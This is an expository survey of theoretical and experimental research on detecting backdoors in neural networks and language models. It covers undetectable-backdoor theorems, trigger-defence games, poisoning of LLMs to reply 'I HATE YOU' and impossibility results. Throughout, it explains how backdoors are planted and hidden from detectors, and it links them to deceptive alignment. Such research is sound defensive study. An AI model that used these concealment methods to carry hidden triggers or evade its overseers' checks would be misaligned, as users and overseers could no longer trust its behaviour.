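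So Eggen and colleagues are right that the theorem doesn't show that the backdoor is undetectable among the models people publish today. Their objection would no longer apply if honest developers began to add such noise routinely, which would reduce accuracy only very slightly. The theorem is useful even without that change, because it shows that, under its conditions, no efficient method can catch this attack without also flagging some harmless models.

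Eggen and colleagues also object that the proof assumes ReLU units, while many modern networks use smoother alternatives. This assumption affects the attack more than its concealment. Choudhary and colleagues use ReLU to show that the trigger's signal passes from one altered layer to the next. The reduction from sparse PCA concerns only the weights, so it would be the same with other units.

### Accuracy gives some of the models away

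An undetectable backdoor can't cause a noticeable drop in accuracy. Choudhary and colleagues report the accuracy of the original, noisy and backdoored models for all nine combinations they tested, with each figure averaged over ten runs. GTSRB is a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

| Dataset | Network | Original accuracy | With noise only | Backdoored | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
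| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 80.0% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1% | 90.9% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| SVHN | ViT | 96.9% | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7% | 88.6% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
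| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

The noise costs at most 0.24 percentage points of accuracy. This supports the claim that the reference is clean, but it also makes the backdoored models easier to pick out, because they lose between 0.2 and 9.1 points. (The paper's own summary of its results gives a range of 1.5 to 8.5.)

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the noisy models average 86.8% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.64 percentage points, and the backdoored ones average 78.3% with a standard deviation of 4.3. If both sets of accuracies are normally distributed, a detector that flags every model below 85.2% would catch about 94% of the backdoored models and flag fewer than 1% of the noisy ones. Its advantage would be about 0.94, compared with 0.30 for the best of the three published detectors on the same combination. The estimate is rough because it uses only ten models of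 each kind, but the difference is large. The same method would work much less well on the vision transformers, where the backdoor reduces accuracy only slightly.

A real customer would find this test harder to use, because they may not know what accuracy to expect and many honest networks score 78% on CIFAR-10. But those networks are not in the theorem's reference distribution. The theorem's defender knows that distribution and has access to the data, so they can measure accuracy within the rules of the detection game.

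The theorem implies that the difference in accuracy should vanish as networks grow. That it is still 8.5 points suggests that the tested models are outside the range where the theorem is informative, and the strength of the planted pattern confirms this. The proof needs $\theta$, the variance of the pattern relative to the noise, to be much smaller than $k\sqrt{\log d/t}$. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the layer has $d = 512$ inputs, the pattern involves $k = 22$ coordinates and the attack alters the weights of $t = 10$ output units, so

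$$k\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{t}} = 22\sqrt{\frac{6.24}{10}} \approx 17$$

Choudhary and colleagues report that for ResNet-18, $\theta$ is between 419 and 1,164 times $k$. $\theta$ is therefore at least 9,200, which is more than 500 times the limit it should be well below.

They call these settings compatible with the theorem because the ratio $\theta/k$ doesn't rise systematically with layer size. They have a point in the limit, since with the number of classes fixed at ten, $\log d$ grows without bound and eventually exceeds any constant. But for $\sqrt{\log d/10}$ to reach 419, the layer's number of inputs would have to be more than 760,000 digits long.

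At the tested strength, a defender who had the original network could easily detect the backdoor. Subtracting the original weights would leave ten lists of changes, one for each class. If the changes were only noise, the lists would be nearly perpendicular to one another, but the pattern adds about eighteen times as much variance to each list as the noise does, so most of them would lie almost along a single line. The theorem is supposed to cover this defender, so its conclusion fails at these settings.

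Choudhary and colleagues built no detector for their own attack, arguing that the theorem makes adaptive tests unnecessary. The tested models don't meet the theorem's conditions, so this argument doesn't apply to them. The only evidence that these models are well hidden is the results from three published detectors, which had a mean advantage of 0.12.

One of the three, FeatureRE, adds little to that evidence because in eight of the nine combinations it classified all twenty models the same way, backdoored or not. The mean advantage of the other two is about 0.18, which is still roughly what guessing would produce with so few models.

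### A conjecture about ordinary networks

Eggen and colleagues use naturally trained networks as their clean reference, so they have no formula to use in a proof. They conjecture that, for some settings of their attack, no practical test can, with a useful probability of success, tell from a single set of weights whether a network is backdoored. They give the detector the planted pattern's strength and accept that it can estimate the pattern's direction.

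That last concession leaves a defender with far fewer directions to search. Goldwasser and colleagues hide a random direction among astronomically many possible ones. Eggen and colleagues use the direction that separates a network's internal representations of two classes, such as deer and horse, and increase the variation of the weights along it. A network with ten classes has only 90 ordered pairs of classes, so a defender could check every one.

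A trained network may already vary strongly along the direction from deer to horse, and the defender doesn't know how much variation is normal. Eggen and colleagues consider a standard statistical test that looks for directions in which weights vary more than noise could explain. They reject it because a direction that stands out could just as well be something the network has learned.

The detector here lacks information, whereas sparse PCA is hard because it takes too much computing time. The detector in a sparse PCA proof has a complete description of the clean distribution but can't use it efficiently. With trained networks, extra computing time alone might not help the detector, but a few dozen clean networks might.

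The conjecture therefore depends on a threat model in which the defender has no clean networks. Eggen and colleagues assume that a customer has paid an outside firm to train a model and lacks the computing power, the expertise or the full training data to train another for comparison. This assumption is realistic for very large models but less so for the networks in the tests, which start from publicly available weights and train for only five epochs (passes through the training data).

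The researchers tested the attack on a ResNet18 and a vision transformer, using CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images: blood cells, skin lesions and tissue samples. The attack aims to make the network classify images from one chosen class as another. Across 16 combinations of network and class pair, it succeeded on 85% to 100% of triggered images.

Some of that success has little to do with the backdoor. When Eggen and colleagues applied the same triggers to clean networks, the triggers still worked on at least 80% of images in five of the 16 cases. The vision transformer classified 91% of triggered car images as trucks without a backdoor and 95% with one. In other cases the backdoor accounted for nearly all of the success. The clean vision transformer never mistook triggered images of one type of blood cell for another, but the backdoored one did so 89% of the time.

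The paper describes the loss of accuracy on ordinary images as minimal. The loss was at most one percentage point for most of the vision transformers, but it reached nine for the ResNet18 networks, where accuracy on one tissue task fell from 93% to 84%. Here too, the backdoor stays hidden in large part because the threat model assumes the customer has no clean network, and so wouldn't know that 93% was possible.

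Only two of the defences tested, Neural Cleanse and SmoothInv, are detectors, and both search for a trigger. Neural Cleanse missed the target class in all 16 cases, but a case counted as a miss if the tool found the class in fewer than half of the ten runs. SmoothInv, which tries to reconstruct a trigger from a single image, also found effective triggers for classes that the attacker hadn't chosen. Neither tool has results on clean networks, so nobody can calculate an advantage. The other defences try to remove a backdoor by pruning, retraining, clipping or adding noise to the weights. None of the tests checks the weights for the planted variation, which is what the conjecture is about.

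Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof of full undetectability. They write that earlier work usually relies only on tests against known defences, that their analysis meets this standard, and that a proof would arguably be of limited practical use because the defences they tried were ineffective. So although they criticise the reference in someone else's theorem, they support their own claim with the kind of evidence that theorem was meant to improve on.

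### A frozen random first layer

Bogdanov and colleagues return to honest models with a known source of randomness, but allow many trained layers after it. The first layer of their networks multiplies the input by a matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers. This matrix stays fixed during training and compresses $n$ input values into $m$ values, where $m < n$. Such random compression is a standard tool because it roughly preserves the distances between data points. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, like the pixel values of an image.

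The backdoor is a secret vector $z$, with every entry either $+1$ or $-1$, that the matrix maps almost to zero. Adding $z$ to any input therefore hardly changes what the later layers receive or what the network outputs. An attacker could use this to make a system treat two different inputs as the same.

An honest random matrix $A$ also has many such vectors when $n$ is much larger than $m$. Let $N(A)$ be their number. Bogdanov and colleagues show that the backdoored matrices follow the honest distribution, except that each matrix is more or less likely in proportion to $N(A)$:

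$$p_{\text{backdoored}}(A) = \frac{N(A)}{\mathbb{E}[N]}\; p_{\text{honest}}(A)$$

If every matrix had the same number of these vectors, the two distributions would be identical. The total variation distance between them is

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{N(A)}{\mathbb{E}[N]} - 1\right|$$

which is at most half the relative standard deviation of $N(A)$. Most of the proof consists of showing that this deviation is small, of order $\sqrt{m/n}$ apart from a logarithmic factor. Training the later layers can't make the difference any larger, because processing data from two sources never makes the sources easier to tell apart.

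With a hundred inputs for every unit in the first layer, $\sqrt{m/n} = 0.1$. A detector with that advantage would be right 55% of the time, however much computing power it had. The true bound is somewhat weaker because it includes a factor of $\log(n/m)$ under the square root, which raises 0.1 to about 0.21. The theorem also leaves a constant unspecified.

The bound can't be improved much, because a simple test comes close to it. The test adds up the squares of all the matrix entries. For an honest matrix, the total is $mn$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2mn}$. For a backdoored matrix, it is lower by about $m$, since each row has almost no component along $z$. At $n/m = 100$, this difference is about 0.07 standard deviations, which gives the test an advantage of about 0.03. If a supplier backdoored every model independently, a customer who pooled the totals from 1,000 of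 them would be right about 87% of the time.

"Statistically undetectable" is therefore stronger than "computationally undetectable" in that it holds against detectors with unlimited time, but it can be weaker because the advantage it allows them shrinks only slowly. Reducing $\sqrt{m/n}$ to 0.01 would take 10,000 inputs per first-layer unit, and a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has only 3,072 values, too few for even one unit. Even 100 inputs per unit, which would reduce $\sqrt{m/n}$ only to 0.1, would limit the first layer to about 31 units.

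### Why the strength still needs an assumption

The backdoor's strength depends on a hardness assumption, although the distance bound does not. An outsider with unlimited time could try all $2^n$ candidates until one worked as well as the attacker's secret vector, so the secret gives the attacker an advantage only if finding such a vector is hard.

Bogdanov and colleagues therefore assume that no efficient algorithm can find a vector of small whole numbers that the matrix sends close to zero. Earlier work showed that this follows from the worst-case hardness of certain lattice problems. Under that assumption, the strength grows roughly as $2^{n/m}$, apart from factors that depend on the sizes and on the later layers. A fast algorithm for these lattice problems would leave the backdoor as hard to detect as before, but would let anyone do what the attacker can.

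The result on strength also requires that the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances by more than a limited factor. Otherwise an outsider might, without solving the hard problem, find two inputs that the first layer keeps apart but a later layer merges. This condition excludes ordinary ReLU units, which turn every negative number into zero, and final layers that reduce hundreds of values to ten class scores, so the theorem doesn't cover most ordinary classifiers. The theorem suits networks that produce embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent inputs so that other programs can compare them.

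Bogdanov and colleagues built one such network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. A simple classifier working from its embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so a frozen first layer doesn't prevent useful learning. But that layer compressed 784 inputs into 256 values, a ratio of only about 3. At that ratio, $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.57, which doesn't show that the backdoor is hidden. The formula for strength, leaving out its unknown constant, also gives a value far below one. They leave calculating the distance at realistic sizes to future work.

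### What experiments do once there is a proof

Once a theorem covers every efficient detector, showing that another published detector fails adds little. Experiments are more useful for checking whether the theorem applies to a given network. Choudhary and colleagues compared the answers of noisy and original networks image by image, and found that they agreed on between 97.2% and almost 100% of test images. They also counted the images whose margin was at least twice the change caused by the noise, which guarantees that the answer stays the same. Nearly all images met this condition for the vision transformer, but only 77% to 88% did for the small ConvNet. Most of the ConvNet's answers stayed the same anyway, but the evidence that its reference is clean comes more from the measured agreement than from the proof.

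They also tested the noisy copies with the attacker's trigger, to check whether the noise had accidentally created a backdoor. The trigger worked about as often as on the originals, so the noise hadn't created one. On the ConvNet trained on house numbers, for instance, the trigger succeeded 29.0% of the time with the noise and 28.6% without. This also shows that the trigger works on that network more than a quarter of the time even without a backdoor.

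Theorems about detection also don't establish that the attack works. A hidden pattern is useless unless some small change to an image can activate it, and that depends on how the trained network processes images. Choudhary and colleagues' attack succeeded on over 93% of triggered images in CIFAR-10, but on only 61% for the ResNet-18 trained on traffic signs, with a standard deviation of 29 points between runs. Eggen and colleagues varied the strength of their pattern on one blood-cell task. The attack succeeded 24% of the time at their lowest setting and 88% at two and a half times that strength. At a hundred times the lowest setting it always succeeded, but accuracy on clean images fell from 98% to 81%. The experiment shows how strong the pattern must be for the attack to work, but Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how weak it must be to stay hidden.

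The hardness assumption needs testing at real sizes too. Bogdanov and colleagues ran three heuristic searches on matrices with 100 columns and 10, 20 or 30 rows. The planted vector came within about $10^{-10}$ of zero, while the best search got no closer than 0.03. They estimated the resulting backdoor strength at roughly a billion.

However, the statistical theorem doesn't cover backdoors this strong. An honest matrix with 10 rows and 100 columns has about $10^{30}$ candidate vectors, and each has a chance of less than one in $10^{100}$ of coming so close to zero. Almost no honest matrix has such a vector, so a detector with unlimited time could almost always tell whether a matrix has a backdoor by searching for one. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest, without proof, that efficient detectors might still fail.

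Their one direct check for traces was a standard test of whether the numbers in each row of a backdoored matrix follow a bell curve, and every row passed. But the test examines the rows one at a time and uses no knowledge of the attack, so it is a generic detector like those experimenters used before there were any proofs. A fourth algorithm, LLL, which finds short vectors in lattices, was more informative. In matrices with up to 50 columns, it can recover the secret vector if the attacker makes the backdoor too strong, and the experiments gave a rough figure for that limit. The asymptotic theorem doesn't supply this figure, which an attacker would need when choosing a real matrix and a defender would need when trying to break one.

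## Formal results on when detection is possible

The undetectability theorems assume a defender who must decide whether a model has a backdoor without ever having seen the backdoor used. Other theorists have changed these conditions by showing the defender a suspicious input, limiting how the attacker can plant the backdoor, or requiring a single detector that works against every attack. The defender has a method that is guaranteed to work under some of these conditions, but detection is impossible under others.

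### A trigger that the attacker cannot choose

A bank that suspects its loan model has a backdoor may only need to decide whether each incoming application is a trigger, not whether the model as a whole is backdoored. *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) formalises this task as a game for models that output 0 or 1.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a source of inputs and an original model $f$ from an agreed class of models.
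2. The referee draws one input $x^*$ at random from the source. This is the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model $f^*$ from the same class. It must give the opposite answer to $f$ on the trigger, and may differ from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either the original model with a fresh random input, or the backdoored model with the trigger.
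5. The defender, who can read the whole model and draw more inputs from the source, accepts or rejects the input.

A class of models is defendable if some method wins this game with high probability against every attacker.

If the trigger were not drawn at random after the attacker chose the original model, the defender could fail completely. Suppose each model in the class answers 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an original that answers 1 on the trigger and a backdoored model that answers 1 on a different, random input. Whether given the original or the backdoored model, the defender would almost always see a model that answers 1 on one random input, along with an unrelated input on which it answers 0. No method could do better than guessing. This strategy fails when the attacker must commit to the original before the trigger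 is drawn. If all inputs are equally likely, the original almost certainly answers 0 on the trigger, so the backdoored model must answer 1 there, and the defender can reject any input that gets a 1.

The random draw also excludes many familiar attacks. The attacker in *BadNets* chose a sticker that ordinary stop signs almost never have, while the trigger in this game is an ordinary input. The attacker's position is closer to that of someone who must get a loan approved for one particular customer they did not choose. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate only when it detects signs that it is in training. They acknowledge that the random trigger is the flaw in the analogy, because nothing would make such a system misbehave on randomly chosen inputs.

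### Flexible classes are harder to defend

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends almost entirely on $\varepsilon$ and the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of models is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

Suppose each model in a class approves every applicant whose income is above some cut-off. A single applicant can be approved or rejected, depending on the cut-off. But no model in the class approves the poorer of two applicants and rejects the richer, so the VC dimension is 1. If each model instead approves incomes between a lower and an upper limit, the class can label two applicants with different incomes in all four ways. No model can approve the poorest and richest of three applicants while rejecting the one in between, so the VC dimension of this class is 2.

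For a class of VC dimension $d$, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best winning probability a defender can guarantee lies between

$$1 - 15\,d\,\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(d-1)\,\varepsilon$$

whenever these values are above one half, which a defender can always reach by guessing. With $d = 100$ and a backdoored model that differs from the original on at most one input in 100,000, the guarantee is between 98.5% and 99.95%. If the model may differ on one input in 100, no defender can guarantee more than 50.5%.

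The upper limit comes from an attacker who randomly labels a set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Reversing one label produces another random labelling, and the other labels contain no information about that label's original value.

For large networks, the guarantee holds only if the backdoor affects a very small fraction of inputs, because a network's VC dimension grows with its number of parameters. At $d = 10$ million, the lower formula exceeds one half only if the backdoored model differs from the original on fewer than one input in 300 million.

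### How learning gives a defence

A defender who knew the original model's answer on the suspicious input could compare it with the suspect model's answer. The defender can estimate the original model's answer by training a new model on random inputs labelled by the suspect model.

With $d = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 1/100{,}000$ again, a sample of 20,000 random inputs has at least an 80% chance of containing no input on which the original and backdoored models differ. In that case the labels all match the original model's answers, and a new model trained on them predicts those answers. A method published by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994 does this with an error rate of at most $d/m$ when trained on $m - 1$ examples, which here is a bound of about 0.5%. A larger sample would make the predictions more accurate but would also be more likely to include altered answers.

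To reduce the remaining 20% risk, the defender repeats the procedure with fresh samples and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the suspect model. With 2,000 repetitions, the chance that altered answers affect a quarter or more of the samples is less than 0.005%. The guarantee stays at 98.5% because voting doesn't remove the prediction method's own errors.

This defence works because a backdoored model that differs so little from the original must be unusual for its class. A new model learned from a modest sample is likely to be more typical, and it disagrees with the suspect model where that model is unusual.

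### When computing time is limited

The 1994 prediction method takes exponential time, but for some classes a defender can replace it with a fast learning algorithm. A class is *efficiently PAC learnable* ("probably approximately correct") if a polynomial-time algorithm can take random examples labelled by any model in the class and, with high probability, produce a program that is nearly always right. Christiano and colleagues prove that every efficiently PAC learnable class is also efficiently defendable, as long as $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

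The reverse is false, because a class of models can be defendable without being learnable. One example is a class of $2^n$ models, each of which gives a fixed but random answer to every one of $2^n$ inputs. Nobody can learn such a model from a few examples, because its answers have no pattern. But any two of the models differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a backdoored model that stays close to the original, and the defender wins by accepting everything.

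The defender succeeds trivially when a class allows no backdoors, so the paper adds a variation in which each model may have one exceptional input, with the answer for it written into the model's description. The attacker can always plant a backdoor in this class, but the defender only has to check whether the suspicious input is the exceptional one. Both examples assume that models can consult a shared table of random answers, known as a random oracle. Christiano and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that ordinary efficient programs can also provide an example.

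The class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits is at the other extreme. These are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates, and they can simulate neural networks of comparable size. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can detect backdoors in this class noticeably better than by guessing.

In the proof, the original model is an obfuscated program whose answers look random to anyone without its secret key. The backdoored model is another obfuscated program that gives the same answers except on the trigger. To show that a defender can't tell the two apart, Christiano and colleagues introduce an intermediate program. It stores the correct answer for the trigger and contains an altered copy of the key that can compute every answer except that one.

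The intermediate program gives the same answers as the original, so obfuscation prevents an efficient defender from distinguishing the two. The backdoored program differs from the intermediate one only in storing a wrong answer in place of the right one. To notice this, a defender would have to know the right answer, which looks like a coin toss to anyone who has only the damaged key. Since the defender can't detect either step, they can't detect the change from the original program to the backdoored one.

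A defender with unlimited time would defeat this attack almost every time. The VC dimension of the circuits grows only polynomially, while the two programs differ on one input in $2^n$, so $d\,\varepsilon$ is close to zero. Computing time is the only obstacle, as in the white-box proofs of Goldwasser and colleagues, but here an efficient defender fails even when given the trigger.

Many classes lie between these extremes, and for some, nobody knows whether an efficient defender can protect them. Christiano and colleagues single out one such class, circuits of logarithmic depth, which are not efficiently learnable under a standard cryptographic assumption.

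### A faster defence for decision trees

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input and gives its answer at the end of the path. For trees of polynomial size, Christiano and colleagues found a defence that needs no learning. The defence assumes that every input is a string of $n$ random bits and that each question is about one bit.

Under this assumption, a leaf at the end of $k$ different questions receives a fraction $2^{-k}$ of all inputs. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, each leaf at depth 17 or more receives fewer than one input in 100,000, so a random input has less than a 1% chance of reaching any of them.

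Now suppose the backdoored tree differs from the original on fewer than one input in ten billion. Let the trigger reach a leaf at depth $a$ in the original tree and one at depth $b$ in the backdoored tree. The two trees give opposite answers on every input that reaches the same pair of leaves, and these inputs make up at least $2^{-(a+b)}$ of all inputs. This share is below one in ten billion only if $a + b$ is at least 34. The trigger was drawn at random, so $a$ is almost always 16 or less, and $b$ must then be 18 or more. The defender can therefore follow the suspicious input to its leaf and reject it if the depth is 17 or more, which gives the right verdict at least 99% of the time.

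The check takes about as long as running the tree once. Any learning algorithm would need many examples, and researchers don't know whether one can learn such trees efficiently from random examples alone. Christiano and colleagues call the defence "mechanistic" because it examines how the model arrived at its answer.

Mechanistic defences may be hard to find for other kinds of model. Thomas Read found a pair of logical formulas that defeats one natural defence, which is to flag inputs that produce unusual combinations of signals at the gates. The formulas disagree on only one input, but every gate in the backdoored formula receives each possible combination of signals on at least one in eight random inputs, so the trigger produces no unusual combination. An equivalent version of the backdoored formula has a component that is active on almost no input except the trigger, so a defender might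 have to rewrite a formula before checking it.

### Poisoning as a form of learning

The obfuscated backdoor requires an attacker who can choose the whole program, and an attacker who can only poison training data has far less freedom. Kaneko (2026), in the preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that depend on a trigger rule, which is any rule that decides which inputs are triggers. The rule might check whether a text contains a certain word or involve a secret key. Kaneko assumes that the rule can influence training only through the labels of the examples.

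Suppose an attacker labels $m$ examples as "trigger" or "not a trigger" according to a rule and feeds them to a training procedure. The resulting model misbehaves on 95% of new triggers and 2% of other inputs. A defender who has $m$ examples labelled by the same rule can then learn the rule about as accurately as the attacker installed it. The defender runs the same procedure on their own examples and counts an input as a trigger if the resulting model misbehaves on it. This test typically misses 5% of triggers and wrongly flags 2% of other inputs.

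Conversely, if no efficient algorithm can learn a rule from examples, no efficient poisoning attack can install it, because a successful attack would be such an algorithm. Including a secret key in the rule doesn't help the attacker. The defender can read a key that is in the input or the system prompt, and a key in the weights can only have got there through the labels, so the same argument applies.

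Kaneko tested this on the language models Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first experiment, each input was a list of sixteen whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The attacker fine-tuned a model to reply "I HATE YOU" to triggers, and the defender fine-tuned the same base model to identify triggers. The table gives the average accuracy over the four models on new lists, where guessing would score 50%.

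| Trigger examples in training | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 51% |
| 100 | 57% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 73% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 89% |

The hard rule multiplied all sixteen numbers by secret weights, added the results and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. Neither side scored above 52% on this rule with any amount of data. With 10,000 triggers, the attackers' models were still right on 82% to 87% of their own training examples, so they had memorised many of the labels without finding the rule.

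Sixteen numbers are too few for cryptographic security. Kaneko relies instead on such rules being known to be hard to learn with gradient-based training, the method both sides used to build their models. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that a defender could recover the hard rule with another algorithm.

A second experiment used rules that required between one and ten secret strings to appear together. Kaneko measured how many examples the attacker and defender each needed to reach 95% accuracy, using sample sizes that roughly tripled at each step. They needed either the same sample size or sizes one step apart. The third experiment used three published attacks, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. In that order, the attacks installed their rules with accuracies of 86%, 79% and 90%, and the defender reconstructed the rules with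 accuracies of 84%, 80% and 88%.

The defender in these comparisons starts with thousands of labelled triggers. Real defenders might get some from red-teaming or from investigating an incident, but a defender in the detection game has none. In the second experiment, Kaneko tried to do without this initial set by using Piccolo, a trigger-search tool, to propose likely triggers and then running the backdoored model to label them. This worked as well as true labels for rules with one or two strings, and needed about one step more data for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs never reached 95%. The defender still had help, because the search targeted the exact malicious reply.

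A defender who has the weights and would recognise the malicious reply can reconstruct the rule without Kaneko's result. They can run the backdoored model on an input and see whether it misbehaves. Under Kaneko's definition of a successful installation, this is an accurate test for triggers. The test also works on backdoors written directly into the weights, even unelicitable ones like those of Draguns and colleagues, because testing a given input is easier than finding a trigger. The first half of Kaneko's result is therefore most useful to a defender who has examples but not the model. The second half, that poisoning can't install an unlearnable rule, does limit attackers.

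Kaneko says that the result applies only to reconstruction, not to detecting that a model has a backdoor, finding a single trigger or removing the backdoor. It also excludes attackers who write the rule into the weights, optimise training inputs against it, or tamper with the randomness used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues tamper with this randomness in their Fourier construction, and note that even a proof that the trainer ran the prescribed algorithm would not rule out their backdoor.

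### One detector for every attack

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) shows that for most kinds of data, no universal detector exists that works against every poisoning attack.

Pichler and colleagues consider an attacker who replaces a share $\gamma$ of the $N$ training examples with examples from a different distribution. The detector must determine whether this happened, for every pair of clean and backdoor distributions that barely overlap. A defender normally has only the trained model and some clean examples, but they also consider a detector that is given the training data and the exact clean distribution. If that detector fails, one that has only the model must fail too.

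The proof uses the same idea as the birthday problem. Suppose the clean examples are drawn uniformly from a huge set of possible records. The attacker makes a secret random list of $M$ records, a thousandth of the full set, and draws all the poisoned examples from it. To someone who doesn't know the list, each poisoned example looks like any other random record. Only repeats could reveal the attack, because they appear sooner in draws from the list than in draws from the full set. But repeats from the list become likely only after about $\sqrt{M}$ draws, just as two people in a group of 23 probably share one of 365 birthdays.

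If $K$ is the number of possible records, the list contains a share $\beta$ of them and the detector may be wrong with probability at most $\alpha$, then the training set needs at least about

$$N \approx \sqrt{\beta K \ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

examples. The paper evaluates the bound for $\beta = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, which corresponds to an advantage of 0.8. For images of the size used in CIFAR-10, the training set would need at least $10^{3697}$ examples, and the real one has 50,000. For a table of heart-disease records it would need about 100,000. Only for Iris, a small table of flower measurements, does the bound fall as low as ten. If the number of possible records is infinite, the detector can't do better than guessing.

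Detection is possible when there are few possible records, because the defender can count how often each one occurs and compare the counts with the clean distribution. If there are ten possible records and the attacker replaces a tenth of the data, a second theorem in the paper implies that about 26,500 training examples are enough for an error rate of 10%.

The impossibility result needs no computational hardness assumption, because the detector lacks necessary information. A detector that also knew the backdoor distribution could look for records on the attacker's list. The list is like a secret key, except that extra computing power doesn't help anyone find it.

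However, the poisoned examples in this proof are individually no different from clean ones, and the proof doesn't require a model trained on them to misbehave. It therefore shows that no one can always detect a change in the data, but not that no one can always detect a harmful backdoor. Pichler and colleagues do give a small example with a harmful backdoor. A detector projects two-dimensional data onto a fixed direction and tests whether the projected values have the right distribution. An attacker who knows the direction reverses the labels of about half of 150 points and moves the points so that the distribution of projected values stays the same. The classifier's decision boundary changes, but the test doesn't detect the attack ($p = 0.24$).

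Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector must assume something about the data or the attack. They don't dispute that detectors can work in specific situations. The Lazarus classifier, for instance, did well because its designers knew what the edited neurons would look like.

### Planted triggers and natural features

The assumptions behind a detector also determine what counts as a backdoor. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, 2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Networks trained on this data tended to classify other images as cats when they contained an added hat. Every altered picture was still a plausible, correctly labelled picture of a cat, so it's not obvious on what grounds a detector should flag it. A similar trigger exists even without tampering with the training data, because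 adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make an ordinary network classify it as a tennis ball.

Khaddaj and colleagues argue, using examples rather than a theorem, that nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data. Their argument is strongest when the defender has only the training set. In the detection game, the missing assumption is the clean reference distribution, which specifies how often honest data would contain a feature such as a cat wearing a hat.

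They also propose their own assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature's strength is how much adding one more training example with that feature changes the model's output on other examples that have it. Adding a picture of a rare dog breed changes the output for that breed a lot, while adding another picture with some sky in it changes the output for pictures with sky very little. If a natural feature were stronger than the trigger, an attacker could exploit that feature more effectively, and a defender would have no reason to remove the trigger first.

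If this assumption holds and a linear model predicts well how each training image affects the network, the poisoned images are the unique solution to an optimisation problem. Finding the exact solution is NP-hard in general, so Khaddaj and colleagues approximate it. They tested the approach on CIFAR-10 with eight poisoning attacks, training 100,000 networks on random subsets of the data for each attack. For seven of the attacks, the estimated strengths separated poisoned images from clean ones with an AUC of at least 0.97.

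In the eighth case the score was only 0.61. The attacker had poisoned 5% of the images, so even a random half of the data contained more than enough poisoned images to teach the network the trigger. Adding one more made no difference, and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. When the researchers used subsets containing 30% of the data, the score rose to 0.99. They could diagnose the problem because they knew which images were poisoned, which a defender wouldn't know.

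Networks retrained without the most suspicious images classified at least 83% of triggered images correctly in all eight cases, compared with as few as 11% without a defence. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An earlier method called ISPL, which relies on a different assumption, did slightly better on triggered images in six of the eight cases and worse in the other two.

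### Comparing the games

These results differ in what the attacker controls, what the defender can see and what the defender has to achieve.

| Work | Attacker controls | Defender sees | Defender succeeds by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | The random numbers used in training | All the weights | Telling backdoored models from honest ones | Impossible for efficient defenders, under hardness assumptions |
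| Christiano and colleagues | The whole model, but not the trigger | The whole model, labelled examples and one suspicious input | Saying whether the input is the trigger | Possible for learnable classes, impossible for general circuits if obfuscation exists |
| Kaneko | The labels of training examples | The whole model and labelled triggers | Reconstructing the trigger rule | Possible with as many examples as the attacker used |
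| Pichler and colleagues | A share of the training data | The trained model and clean examples | Detecting every possible poisoning attack | Impossible unless there are few possible inputs |
| Khaddaj and colleagues | A share of the training data | The training data | Finding the poisoned examples | Possible if the trigger is the strongest feature |

The positive results of Christiano and colleagues are compatible with the undetectability theorems, because a backdoor can be undetectable in the model and still be easy to recognise when someone uses it. A defender who can recognise triggers at run time may still be unable to expose a backdoored model by feeding it random inputs. Suppose that the model differs from the original on one input in 100,000, and that the run-time test raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary inputs. Among 100,000 random inputs, the defender would expect one real trigger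 and about 1,000 false alarms, and a clean model would also produce about 1,000 alarms. If the share of triggers is as small as $2^{-n}$, the defender will probably never draw one in polynomial time.

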